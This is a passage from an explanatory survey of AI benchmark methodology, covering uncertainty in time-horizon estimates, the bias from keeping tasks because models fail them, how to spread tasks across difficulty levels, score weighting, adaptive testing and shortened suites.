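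A lower bound taken from a fitted curve also depends on the analysis. For Claude Opus 4.6, removing the public tasks and adjusting for noise gave horizons of 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 13 minutes with two of the alternative curves, both slightly below the published interval's lower end of 5.3 hours. An evaluator who needs a cautious bound, for example to decide whether a system requires stricter safeguards, should calculate it under several reasonable analyses. If the danger is that a system may be too capable, the upper bound matters more, but a saturated suite cannot provide one.

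It is often more honest to report a range than a single figure. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures the model's ability when it has to answer without first writing out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra came close to saturating the suite, so the paper estimates its 50% horizon at between eight minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes.

The 80% horizon has the advantage that more of the suite's tasks lie on both sides of it. Claude Opus 4.6's was a little over an hour, far below the 30-hour limit. It still nearly doubled when METR counted the short tasks as solved, so it is sensitive to the choice of curve. But an evaluator can check the estimate directly against the system's pass rate on tasks that take people about an hour.

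Growth rates between successive systems are much less certain. Cotra puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later. An increase from five hours to 12 implies a doubling time of two months, but the low end of the later model's interval implies about 30 months and the high end about 20 days. That range is somewhat too wide, since both models attempted the same tasks, but it shows that one estimate near the upper limit of a suite's difficulty can't establish that progress is accelerating.

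Trends over many systems are more robust. ErnestScribbler found that the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. An error factor that varies with task length would bias the doubling time. For instance, METR may have hired stronger programmers for harder tasks, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the available data.

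Even if time horizons are measured accurately, a steady rise in them need not mean a steady rise in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with a model that doesn't assume a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30, but rises almost steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their model predicted held-out results better than the shared-slope curve did.

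Nguyen and Fithian point out that there is no reason to expect tasks beyond 30 hours to follow the same line. A small improvement could more than triple a system's horizon if difficulty levelled off between 30 and 100 hours, while a large improvement might barely change the horizon if difficulty rose steeply. They suggest plotting estimated ability directly when the conversion to human time is in doubt. That estimate is still uncertain for a system that solves nearly every task.

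Extrapolated horizons can also differ greatly from estimates based on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) cites an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading systems of September 2026, inferred from their scores on other benchmarks. This is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes for its own internal work. The two figures cover different kinds of task, so the gap does not measure the error in the extrapolation, but it does show why a horizon inferred beyond the tested range is a poor guide to how long a system can work unsupervised.

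## The bias from choosing tasks because models fail them

When a suite becomes too easy for the strongest systems, its designers often look for harder tasks by running current models on a pool of candidates and keeping the tasks that the models fail or seldom solve. This makes the suite harder, but it also selects partly for bad luck and for the particular weaknesses of the filter models, the models whose results decide which tasks stay. Scores on the chosen tasks can then be too low, and more so for some models than for others.

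### Filters in recent coding suites

Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCodeBench*, applied a mild filter to coding problems that language models had generated. They sampled ten answers to each problem from DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a moderately capable model, and discarded the problem if all ten were correct. This removed 25.1% of the Python problems.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) left out far more in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They repaired SWE-Bench Pro and cut it to 642 tasks, but the best system then solved 99.4% of them, so they also selected a "Hard split" of tasks that at least two of five model families had failed. Only 54 tasks qualified, and expert review reduced these to 51, which leaves out 92% of the suite.

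*BenchEvolver* (2026) rewrites contest problems that models already solve into harder ones, and keeps a new problem only if the combined pass rate of eight models is between 5% and 75%. The lower limit is meant to exclude faulty problems. The resulting suite, LiveCodeBench-Plus, has 91 problems and scores the same models that were used to filter them. On the harder problems, the average pass rate fell from 87.0% for the originals to 45.7% for the new versions. Some of that drop probably comes from the upper limit, which removes any new problem that the models solve more than 75% of the time.

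### Why scores recover on a fresh run

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 1,000 tasks. A designer runs it three times on every task and keeps the tasks it fails every time. About 125 tasks will be kept by chance (1,000 × 0.5³). The model scores 0% on them in the runs used for selection, but it would solve about half of them in a fresh run, because its chance of solving each one is still 50%. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Results picked for being extreme are usually extreme partly by luck, so they tend to be closer to the average when measured again.

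Real pools also contain easy and hard tasks. The next table gives the expected results for a pool of 1,000 tasks in which the model has a 90% chance on 400 tasks, a 50% chance on another 400 and a 10% chance on the other 200.

| Rule for keeping a task | Tasks kept | Score in the selection runs | Score in a fresh run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fails its only run | 420 | 0% | 37% |
| Model fails 3 of 3 runs | 196 | 0% | 20% |
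| Model fails 10 of 10 runs | 70 | 0% | 10% |
| Model fails at least 8 of 10 runs | 208 | 9% | 14% |

With three runs, 50 of the 196 tasks kept are ones the model solves half the time. If the designer published the model's 0% score on the kept tasks, an equally good rival not used in the selection would appear 20 points better, and so would an update to the model that changed nothing.

More runs reduce the error. But requiring a model to fail all ten runs also discards most of the hard tasks, because a model with a 10% chance of solving a task succeeds at least once in ten runs about 65% of the time. Allowing up to two successes keeps nearly all of them and brings the two scores within five points of each other.

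In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) measured this effect on real coding runs. They reanalysed SkillsBench, which tests coding systems on the same tasks with and without "skills" (folders of instructions and scripts). They selected the system-task pairs that averaged at least 80% without skills. In the runs used for selection, adding skills seemed to lower the score by 16.1 points. In runs they had set aside, the drop was only 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from a 4.0-point loss to a 3.1-point gain. The no-skills runs used for selection had gone unusually well, which made the runs with skills look bad by comparison.

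Zhang and Long also selected the pairs in which skills seemed to do harm. The average loss in these pairs was 56.2 points in the runs used to select them, but only 9.9 points in the runs set aside. The interval around 9.9 excludes zero, so the loss was not due to luck alone, but the selection had greatly exaggerated it.

Luck may play a large part in which coding tasks models fail, and so in which tasks are selected. When Dan and colleagues ran three models with three scaffolds, once per task, 65% of the variation in success remained after they accounted for the task, the model and the scaffold. Some of that remaining variation may reflect lasting strengths of particular models on particular tasks, but a single failure is still weak evidence that a task is hard.

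### Tasks in the wrong band

Luck also misplaces tasks when designers sort them into difficulty bands. A task that a model solves half the time belongs in the middle band for that model. After four runs, however, it has a 6.25% chance of looking always solved and a 6.25% chance of looking never solved. Out of 200 such tasks, about 25 would land in the wrong band. In general, if the true pass rate is p, the chance that n runs all give the same result is

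pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

| True pass rate | 4 runs | 8 runs | 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 80% | 41% | 17% | 2.8% |
| 95% | 81% | 66% | 44% |

Eight runs are therefore enough to recognise most tasks in the centre of the middle band, but tasks near its edges need many more.

Chou and colleagues labelled their problems using the same ten samples they had used for filtering. They labelled a problem hard if DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite never solved it, medium if it solved it one to five times, and easy if it solved it more often. Under this rule, a problem with a true pass rate of 50% has a 38% chance of being labelled easy, and one with a true pass rate of 20% has an 11% chance of being labelled hard. Of the 3,920 problems in the final suite, 2,428 are labelled hard, and some of these probably belong in the medium group.

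Tasks placed in the wrong difficulty group by chance can mislead a study of scaffolds. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) ran four models on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks with a baseline scaffold, and sorted the tasks into ones that the models usually solved, solved inconsistently or usually failed. It then chose 31 tasks, balanced across the three groups, to observe both improvements and regressions. Even if a new scaffold made no difference, some tasks would move out of the failed group and others out of the solved group by chance, which would look like improvements and regressions. Rerunning the baseline scaffold on the chosen tasks would show how much movement to expect by chance.

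Statistical shrinkage corrects an observed pass rate by pulling it towards the average of the whole pool:

estimate = (c + w × m) / (n + w)

Here c is the number of successes in n runs, m is the pool's average pass rate, and w is the weight given to that average, measured in runs. The weight depends on how much the observed pass rates vary. If they vary no more than chance would explain, as in the pool where the model has a 50% chance of passing every task, w is effectively infinite and every estimate is 50%. In the mixed pool, where m is 58%, the rates vary much more, so w is only about 1.7. A task that the model fails three times out of three then gets an estimate of (0 + 1.7 × 0.58) / (3 + 1.7), or 21%, which is close to the model's true pass rate of 20% on such tasks.

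Shrinkage cannot show which of the failed tasks are easier. Finding that out takes more runs. Shrinkage also requires the results for the discarded tasks. Someone who has only the 196 tasks left after filtering sees a 0% pass rate on every one and has no wider average to pull those rates towards. Item response theory can include a similar correction. Ge and colleagues estimated difficulty using hierarchical priors, which pull extreme values towards the average.

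### Why filtering can be unfair to the filter models

Fresh runs remove the effect of luck, but a filter model can still be at a disadvantage because models of similar overall ability are good at different tasks. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, the task scores of the two leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had a correlation of only 0.42. Vrdoljak and colleagues found 14 tasks on which the two models' five-run averages differed by at least 40 points, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to luck.

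If designers keep only the tasks that one model fails, they remove tasks that suit that model and keep ones that suit other models. That model should then score lower than an equally able model that they didn't use to choose tasks.

Suppose that models A, B and C each solve 600 of 1,000 tasks, and that a model's result on a given task never changes. Any two models share 450 solved tasks, and all three share 375.

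| Tasks removed | Tasks kept | A's score | B's score | C's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Those that A solves | 400 | 0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Those that both A and B solve | 550 | 27% | 27% | 41% |
| Those that all three solve | 625 | 36% | 36% | 36% |

The models are equally strong, but whenever a filter leaves one out, that model scores higher than a model used in the filter. Repeating the runs would not help, because the results don't depend on chance.

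*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested the argument on 18 language models. It used four datasets, two about whether one sentence follows from another and two of multiple-choice questions that require common sense. Its filter trained simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of the questions and removed those the classifiers usually got right. The filter made the tests harder for nearly all models. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

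When Phang and colleagues filtered with the same base model they were evaluating, nearly every model fell several places in the ranking and none rose. They had trained the filtering copy and the evaluated copy separately, so the drop reflects weaknesses that the two copies share. The rankings of models unrelated to the filter also changed a lot from one filter to another, partly because scores bunched together near chance.

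They saw signs of the same penalty in a dataset that people wrote specifically to fool certain models. RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on the two rounds of questions aimed at it, while most other models scored at about chance.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) provides newer evidence from a legal exam with four answer options per question. Ovcharov removed the questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the options alone. Given only the options for the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5%. Other models' scores fell more if their answers tended to match Haiku's. The correlation was 0.892 across 12 models, but it fell to 0.577 without one model that chose option A almost every time.

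The filter also removed questions that were easy in general, since 11 of the 12 other models scored between 52% and 79% on the removed questions. Which questions a filter removes therefore depends on both their real difficulty and the quirks of the filter model.

Neither study tested coding systems, so the size of the penalty on a coding suite is uncertain. One result from SWE-Bench Pro V2 fits the pattern. On the 591 tasks outside the Hard split, Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 12 and GPT-5.6-Terra failed 42. On the 51 tasks inside it, Gemini failed 21 and Terra failed 7. Filtering would tend to produce this reversal if Gemini was one of the filter models and Terra was not. But Dan and colleagues do not name the filter models when they state the rule, and Gemini may simply be weak on this kind of task.

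The penalty does not necessarily determine a ranking. ExpertCrowd-SWE's task writers tested their drafts on Claude Opus 5, yet its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, had the highest score. Without that testing, its lead might have been larger or the same. The question also arises outside coding, for instance with Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, whose easy questions were developed from ones that some model had failed.

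### The case for filtering

Without some filter, a designer may end up with a suite that can't separate the strongest systems. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) began with 599 candidate tasks, but leading models did so well on them that the models were hard to tell apart. According to Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, the most common reason for rejecting tasks proposed for Terminal-Bench 3 was that they were too easy.

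Filtering also saves money. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 candidate tasks and plans to test 20 systems five times on each. That takes 100,000 runs. Filtering with three runs per task and then testing the systems on 200 tasks takes 23,000. According to the Terminal-Bench 3 records, 28,801 runs cost $105,933, or about $3.70 each. At that rate, filtering would reduce the cost from about $370,000 to $85,000.

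Filtering can also save reviewers' time. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, engineers spent 404 hours judging the problems that automated audits had reported in 200 tasks. A smaller suite needs less of this work in total, though each task that remains after filtering needs closer checking. Of 125 tasks that no system had honestly solved, Lue Chee Lip and colleagues could confirm only 78 as usable.

These are good reasons to spend most of the budget on harder tasks, but they don't justify publishing the selection runs as scores or treating the filter models' scores as directly comparable with those of other models.

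### Ways to reduce the bias

The remedy that needs the fewest extra runs is to select tasks with one set of runs and score the systems with another. In the example with 196 surviving tasks, rerunning the filter model three times on each takes only 588 runs, compared with the 3,000 used for selection. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), a study of what changes when users switch between model versions, went further. It tried three models ten times each on small samples from 11 benchmarks, chose three of the benchmarks, and kept the trial results out of its main analysis. For two of the three, it drew the questions for the main analysis at random from the benchmark's pool, which avoids choosing individual questions for their results.

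Fresh runs are necessary anyway if the tasks change after selection. Dan and colleagues edited the instructions of 39 of their 51 Hard tasks after choosing them, so earlier results would be for different versions of those tasks. Fresh runs remove the error due to luck, but they don't help with models A, B and C.

Filtering with a panel of models spreads the disadvantage across the panel. Phang and colleagues suggest a diverse panel, and *APEX-Accounting* used one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But the panel's members can still be at a disadvantage to models outside it, as A and B were to C. Designers should check the results before assuming that models from different companies are unrelated. In Ovcharov's study, models from Mistral and Amazon gave the same answer as Claude Haiku more often than Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.6 did.

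Another option is to filter tasks with models that will not appear in the comparison. This avoids directly penalizing any of the compared models, but relatives of the filter models may still be affected. An old or weak filter model also removes only the easiest tasks, as DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite did.

Keeping a random sample of the discarded tasks can correct both kinds of bias. In the mixed pool, the designer could keep all 196 tasks that the model failed three times, along with a random 80 of the other 804. The estimated score on the original pool is then

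(196 × score on the failed tasks + 804 × score on the sampled tasks) / 1,000

In fresh runs, the filter model would score about 20% on the first group and 67% on the second, for a weighted average of 58%, which is its true average on the pool. The same weighting would give A, B and C 60% each on average, whichever of them was the filter. This method uses 276 tasks instead of 1,000 and has a standard error of about four points, nearly all of it from the small sample. However, many of the sampled tasks will be easy for the leading systems and so will be of little use for determining which of them is stronger.

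Designers can avoid filter models by using human criteria to choose hard tasks. For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those in the previous version, and its tasks have 43% more criteria that a solution must meet to earn any credit. The eight models listed for both versions scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on the previous version and between 17.7% and 45.5% on the new one. Stricter grading may account for some of the change.

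This approach is expensive, because the developers spent over 40 hours on each task. At $50 an hour, METR's lowest rate for programmers, that is at least $2,000 per task. People can also misjudge what is difficult for AI systems, so designers still need trial runs to check whether the tasks are hard enough. Predicting difficulty from a task's contents, as Ge and colleagues did, is cheaper and doesn't depend on chance results from one model. But the predictions are based on earlier systems' results and may reproduce the weaknesses those systems share.

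Designers should publish the rule they use, whatever their method. Terminal-Bench removed tasks from version 4.0 as saturated if every model in the latest generation solved them in all five runs, and only two tasks met this standard. Readers can use a rule like this to work out how often luck would remove a useful task. For example, if six models each had a 90% chance of solving a task in any given run, they would all succeed in all five runs about 4% of the time.

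Such calculations aren't possible when the selection rule is vaguer. *ContextBench* (2026), which tests how well coding systems find the relevant parts of a project, excludes tasks that "most models" solve or on which models differ little, and this stage removed more tasks than any other. Vrdoljak and colleagues state that they selected their final 100 tasks for difficulty against current frontier models, but they give no threshold and don't report how many tasks they rejected for being too easy. A complete account would include the filter models and their scaffolds, the number of runs, the threshold, the size of the original pool, and whether any selection runs count towards the scores. Publishing the results for the discarded tasks as well would let others calculate the shrinkage estimates.

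## How to spread tasks across levels of difficulty

Designers have to decide how many tasks to include at each level of difficulty, and the best mix depends on the purpose of the suite. An evaluator may want to compare today's leading systems, follow progress for several years, check whether a system has reached a certain level of ability, or predict how well it will do in everyday use.

### Two suites of 100 tasks

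Suppose one designer writes 100 tasks of difficulty 0 in the one-parameter model, and another writes 20 tasks at each of the difficulties −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. A system attempts each task once. As before, a task provides P(1 − P) units of information, where P is the system's chance of solving it, and the standard error of the estimate of the system's ability is one divided by the square root of the total information.

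A system with an ability of 4 has a 98.2% chance of solving each task in the concentrated suite. The 100 tasks together provide only 1.77 units of information, which gives a standard error of 0.75. In the spread suite, the 20 hardest tasks provide 5 units, the next 20 provide 2.1 and the other 60 provide 0.4. The total is 7.5, which gives a standard error of 0.36.

| Ability of the system | Standard error, concentrated suite | Standard error, spread suite |
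|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 2.01 | 0.63 |

The concentrated suite is much more precise for systems near its own difficulty. At an ability of 0, the spread suite would need about 252 tasks to match it. At an ability of 4, however, the concentrated suite would need about 425 tasks to match the spread one. At its existing size, it would also give such a system a perfect score about 16% of the time, which yields no finite estimate of ability. The two suites are equally precise at an ability of about 2.1, where a system solves 89% of the concentrated suite.

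### Matching the mix to the purpose

To compare today's leading systems, a designer should concentrate tasks at the difficulty where those systems succeed about half the time. If their abilities are near 4, the smallest gap between two of them that 100 tasks at that difficulty can detect with 80% power is about 0.8 units. The smallest detectable gap is about 1.4 units with the spread suite and about 3 with the suite concentrated at 0.

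A suite meant to track progress for years needs tasks spread from the best systems' current ability upward. If those systems start at 0, tasks at −4 and −2 will add little to any later measurement of them. With 25 tasks at each of 0, 2, 4 and 6, the standard error stays between 0.29 and 0.33 as their ability rises from 0 to 6. The drawback is that the suite will contain many tasks that no current system solves, and the designer has to make sure that those tasks are sound.

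If an evaluator wants to know whether a system's ability exceeds a threshold, the tasks should be about as hard as that threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2 and the system's true ability is 2.5. With 100 tasks at a difficulty of 2, the estimate would wrongly fall below the threshold less than 1% of the time, compared with about 6% for the spread suite. The threshold suite measures very strong and very weak systems poorly, but it still puts them on the correct side of the threshold.

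To predict performance in use, an evaluator needs an average over real jobs rather than an estimate of ability. If 70% of users' jobs are easy, easy tasks should make up 70% of the score, even though they provide little evidence of which system is stronger.

### Comparing a suite with a target mix

In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) offer a way to check whether a suite has the intended mix. They estimate the difficulty of each task with the one-parameter model, then rescale the results so that the suite's easiest task is at 0 and its hardest at 1. They measure how far, on average, the tasks would have to move along this scale to match the target mix. They also measure the largest gap between neighbouring tasks.

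Suppose a suite has five tasks, at difficulties 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1, and the target is an even spread, with tasks at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The tasks would have to move by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, an average of 0.22, which is the suite's distance from the target. The largest gap is 0.7, between the two hardest tasks.

Three theorems connect these measures to the conclusions that a suite can support. One limits the error in comparing two systems when the suite's mix of difficulties differs from the target mix. Let L be the fastest rate at which the gap between the systems' pass rates changes along the difficulty scale. The gap on the suite differs from the gap on the target mix by at most L times the distance between the two mixes. For example, if the gap changes by at most 2 percentage points per tenth of the scale, L is 20 points over the full scale, and a suite at a distance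 of 0.15 is off by at most 3 points. That suite will rank the two systems in the right order if their gap on the target mix is more than 3 points.

This guarantee can be weak. For two systems one unit apart in the one-parameter model, on a suite whose difficulties span eight units, L is about 74 points and the limit rises to 11. The guarantee also doesn't cover chance variation in the runs, which adds to the possible error.

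Another theorem justifies an even spread as the default target. Suppose a designer knows the average gap between two systems over the whole scale, but not where on the scale it arises. An even spread is the only target that preserves the average gap in every case. For example, if one system's entire advantage lies in the hardest tenth of the scale, a suite with only 5% of its tasks there will show half the average gap.

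The remaining theorem concerns improvements that affect only part of the difficulty scale. If that part is wider than the suite's largest gap, it must contain at least one task, so enough runs will reveal the improvement. Otherwise it may contain no tasks, and then no number of runs can reveal the improvement.

Sun and colleagues measured how far 25 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science and other areas depart from an even spread of difficulty. Ten had a distance of at least 0.10, and eight had a gap of at least 0.10. The table gives their results for two collections of short Python problems (HumanEval and MBPP+), a set of programming olympiad problems (USACO) and a 50-task selection from SWE-bench Verified.

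| Suite | Tasks | Distance from an even spread | Largest gap | Five largest gaps added together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 | 0.423 |
| MBPP+ | 378 | 0.163 | 0.049 | 0.214 |
| USACO | 307 | 0.080 | 0.082 | 0.354 |
| SWE-bench selection | 50 | 0.053 | 0.149 | 0.469 |

MBPP+ has tasks along most of the scale, but far too many are concentrated in some parts. The SWE-bench selection is spread fairly evenly overall but has wide gaps between tasks. Small suites tend to have gaps, and even with 50 tasks placed at random, the largest would average about 0.09. HumanEval's gap is harder to justify, since the largest gap among 164 random tasks would typically be only about 0.03.

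The figures for HumanEval and MBPP+ come from 12 open models, and those for the other two suites come from systems of GPT-5's generation or earlier, so the figures may not hold for newer systems.

### Filling the gaps with rewritten tasks

Sun and colleagues also tried to fill gaps automatically. Their method, BenchFill, uses a language model to rewrite existing questions whose difficulty is near the middle of a gap. Another model checks the answers. The 12 models used for the original estimates then attempt each new question, so that its difficulty can be estimated on the same scale. The best rewrites become the starting point for the next round, and human experts review the final selection.

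On eight benchmarks, adding three questions to each cut the combined width of the three largest gaps by 33% on average. Plain rewriting with the same budget cut it by 18%, and perfectly placed questions would have cut it by 35%. None of the eight was a coding suite, and filling a gap in one would probably take more work because a rewritten coding task also needs a working environment and sound tests.

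A smaller gap is useful only if it helps the suite detect improvements it would otherwise miss. To test this, the team trained three models to improve at difficulties near one gap in each of three AIME mathematics contests. The original 30 questions showed no improvement in any of the models, but adding one BenchFill question was enough to show improvement in all three.

The reported averages show that these improvements were narrow. Each model attempted every question 32 times before training and 32 times after, and successes on the added question rose by 23, 27 and 32. The last model went from never solving that question to always solving it, while its score on the other 30 rose by only 0.2 points. That looks more like learning one type of question than ordinary progress. The experiment shows that a suite can miss a very narrow gain, but general improvement would usually show up on many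 tasks at once.

### Is an even spread a good default?

Sun and colleagues state that their theorem "does not claim that the uniform distribution is universally optimal", and that an uneven spread is not a flaw when it suits the purpose. The theorem applies to a designer who knows nothing about where the systems differ, but evaluators usually know something. For example, if all the leading systems solve nearly every task in the easier half of the scale, any large difference between them must be in the harder half.

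The scale also depends heavily on two tasks, the easiest and the hardest. Suppose a suite has 100 tasks spread evenly between difficulties of −2 and 2, and a designer adds one with a difficulty of 6. The original tasks then occupy only the lower half of the scale. The distance from an even spread rises from almost zero to about 0.25, and the largest gap becomes 0.5. Both values are worse than for any of the 25 benchmarks, although the suite still has all its original tasks. If the extra task later turns out to be broken, removing it reverses the change.

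A wide gap does not necessarily make a suite less precise either. The spread suite of 100 tasks has gaps of 0.25, wider than in any of the 25 benchmarks. Yet its standard error for a system with an ability of 3, in the middle of a gap, is 0.33, close to the values on either side. In the one-parameter model, a gain in ability raises the chance of success on every task, so tasks on both sides of a gap help measure that gain. Gaps matter more when systems improve at some difficulties and not at others.

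Sun and colleagues found some evidence for an even spread. They removed questions from eight mathematics benchmarks to make the spread of difficulty in each more even, then compared each benchmark's ranking of 12 models with the ranking from the other seven. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while removing questions at random left it at 0.895. Much of the gain came from one benchmark, and three did not improve. The models ranged from very weak to strong, so the result is weak evidence about whether an even spread helps distinguish the leading models from each other.

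*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) compared two ways of selecting tasks from eight benchmarks, most of them for coding or computer use. One kept only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts had solved, and the other took the same number of tasks evenly from across the range of pass rates. The mid-range selection ranked systems more like the full benchmark did, with an average rank correlation of 0.910 compared with 0.875 for the even selection. Choosing only the hardest tasks gave 0.638, because most systems failed them all.

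The advantage was smaller on the main coding suites, with correlations of 0.980 versus 0.979 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, 0.920 versus 0.902 on the SWE-bench selection, and 0.938 versus 0.914 on USACO. These correlations cover systems of very different strength. To compare only leaders, an evaluator should judge difficulty by the leaders' own pass rates, since a task that half of all systems solve may be one that every leader solves.

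### How weights can reverse a ranking

The mix of tasks in a suite doesn't have to match the weights used in its score. A suite can have equal numbers of easy, middle and hard tasks, and the evaluator can then weight each level to suit a particular purpose. For example, if system E is more reliable on easy tasks and system F is better at hard ones, the weights can determine which system scores higher.

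| Band | E's pass rate | F's pass rate | Equal weights | Weights for everyday use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 92% | 1/3 | 70% |
| Middle | 60% | 58% | 1/3 | 25% |
| Hard | 10% | 30% | 1/3 | 5% |

With equal weights, F leads E by 60.0% to 56.0%. With the weights for everyday use, E leads by 84.1% to 80.4%. Both rankings are valid, because each measures performance on a different mix of work. If the middle band keeps its 25%, F takes the lead once hard jobs make up more than about 19% of the work. Publishing the pass rate for each band lets readers apply their own weights.

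In the one-parameter model, only luck could cause such a reversal, because the stronger system has a better chance on every task. Weights can then change the size of the gap but not which system is ahead. The reversal depends on E and F being better at different tasks, as real systems often are.

Unequal weights also magnify the effect of errors in the tasks that count more. If the suite has 30 tasks in each band, one easy task counts 14 times as much as one hard task under the everyday weights, so a single faulty easy task can change the score by 2.3 points.

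Evaluators can also let the results determine the weights. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) does this for 820 general reasoning problems, many of which give partial credit. Each problem in effect gives its own estimate of a system's ability, and the final score is the average of these estimates, each weighted by the square of the problem's discrimination. A problem with a discrimination of 2 therefore counts 16 times as much as one with 0.5. The estimated abilities span about three units, with 95% intervals of roughly ±0.05 for most models.

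This method also handles missing results. GPT-5.4's "X-High" setting failed to return a usable answer in 2.3% of attempts, so its plain average was below that of the "High" setting. When Patel and colleagues treated those attempts as missing, X-High scored higher than High. Treating them as missing is fair if the infrastructure failed, but a coding system that runs out of time may deserve to lose the points. Discrimination weights also can't replace weights based on use, because they may give little weight to the work a user cares about most.

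### Choosing tasks to suit each system

An evaluator with a large suite that covers a wide range of difficulty can avoid running every task on every system. Adaptive testing chooses each task based on the system's results so far. Some school and university exams use this method, and Ge and colleagues tried it on SWE-bench Verified. The evaluator first estimates the tasks' difficulty and discrimination from earlier systems' results, a step called calibration. The evaluator then gives the new system the task that is most informative at its current estimated ability, updates the estimate, and repeats the process.

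Suppose all tasks have a discrimination of 1, and the evaluator initially assumes that abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The system first gets a task with a difficulty of 0. If it succeeds, its estimated ability rises to 0.40, so the next task has a difficulty of 0.40. Another success would raise the estimate to 0.74, while a failure would lower it to 0.07.

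Skipping tasks that would add little information makes the test shorter. For a system with an ability of 4, the 40 hardest tasks in the spread suite provide 95% of the information in all 100. Running only those 40 raises the standard error of the ability estimate from 0.36 to 0.38.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* tested adaptive testing on six question-answering benchmarks, using results from 102 language models for calibration. It followed six other models through their training and checked how well the estimates predicted each model's rank on a related benchmark. With 10 questions, the average error was 10.1 places for adaptive testing and 20.0 for the plain score on random questions. With 500 questions, the errors were 8.3 and 9.1 places. On MMLU, adaptive testing predicted ranks better than random selection with fifty times as many questions, and its estimates fluctuated less.

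The method can also stop once the estimate is precise enough. For one model, that took about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through. The method also avoided most faulty questions, because they tend to have low discrimination. A set of 100 adaptively chosen MMLU questions contained 0.01 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.75 in a random set.

Truong and colleagues also used adaptive testing to measure how ability grows with the computing power used in training. They needed only 50 questions per benchmark for each new model, though the ten benchmarks had 37,682 questions in total.

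Adaptive testing has practical drawbacks for coding suites. The choice of each task depends on the previous result, so an evaluator whose runs take hours would probably have to choose tasks in batches. Raw scores are also no longer a fair way to compare systems, since a strong system and a weak one may both solve about half of the tasks they receive. The evaluator can compare only the systems' estimated abilities, which depend on accurate calibration.

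Calibration is least reliable for the strongest new systems. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* warns that tasks no calibration model has solved all receive effectively the same maximum difficulty. A stronger new model will quickly reach these tasks, and the method cannot rank them by difficulty. If the model solves half of them, its estimated ability will be about equal to that shared difficulty, whether the tasks are slightly or vastly harder than the rest. The remedy is to refit the difficulties as new results arrive.

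### Shortened suites

A simpler way to save money is to test every system on the same small set of tasks. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) reduced MMLU's 14,000 questions to 100. They grouped questions by difficulty and the abilities they required, took one from each group, and weighted it by the group's size. They also used item response theory to predict results on the questions they left out. On average, the estimated scores were within about 2 points of the full scores.

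For a model that answers about 65% of the questions correctly, 100 random questions would give an average error of about 3.8 points. The careful selection was therefore about as accurate as roughly 400 random questions. An error of 2 points is acceptable for a rough score, but leading systems often differ by less than that.

Ndzomga's rule of keeping only tasks with pass rates of 30% to 70% cuts Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 89 tasks to 39, the SWE-bench selection from 50 to 21, and USACO from 307 to 93. A typical run of the SWE-bench selection cost $163, and the rule would save about $95 of that.

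The rule preserves rankings better than scores. When Ndzomga predicted results for systems with an unfamiliar scaffold, the best selection methods explained 65% of the variation in full scores, down from 90% when only one system was missing from the calibration data. The rank correlation fell only from 0.95 to 0.92. However, a correlation of 0.92 across a wide range of systems can still leave the top systems in the wrong order.

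Keeping only the middle of the range also makes a spread suite more like the concentrated suite, which measures a system with an ability of 4 poorly. Ndzomga warns that a sudden jump in ability can invalidate the selected tasks, and that evaluators then need to rerun the full suite.

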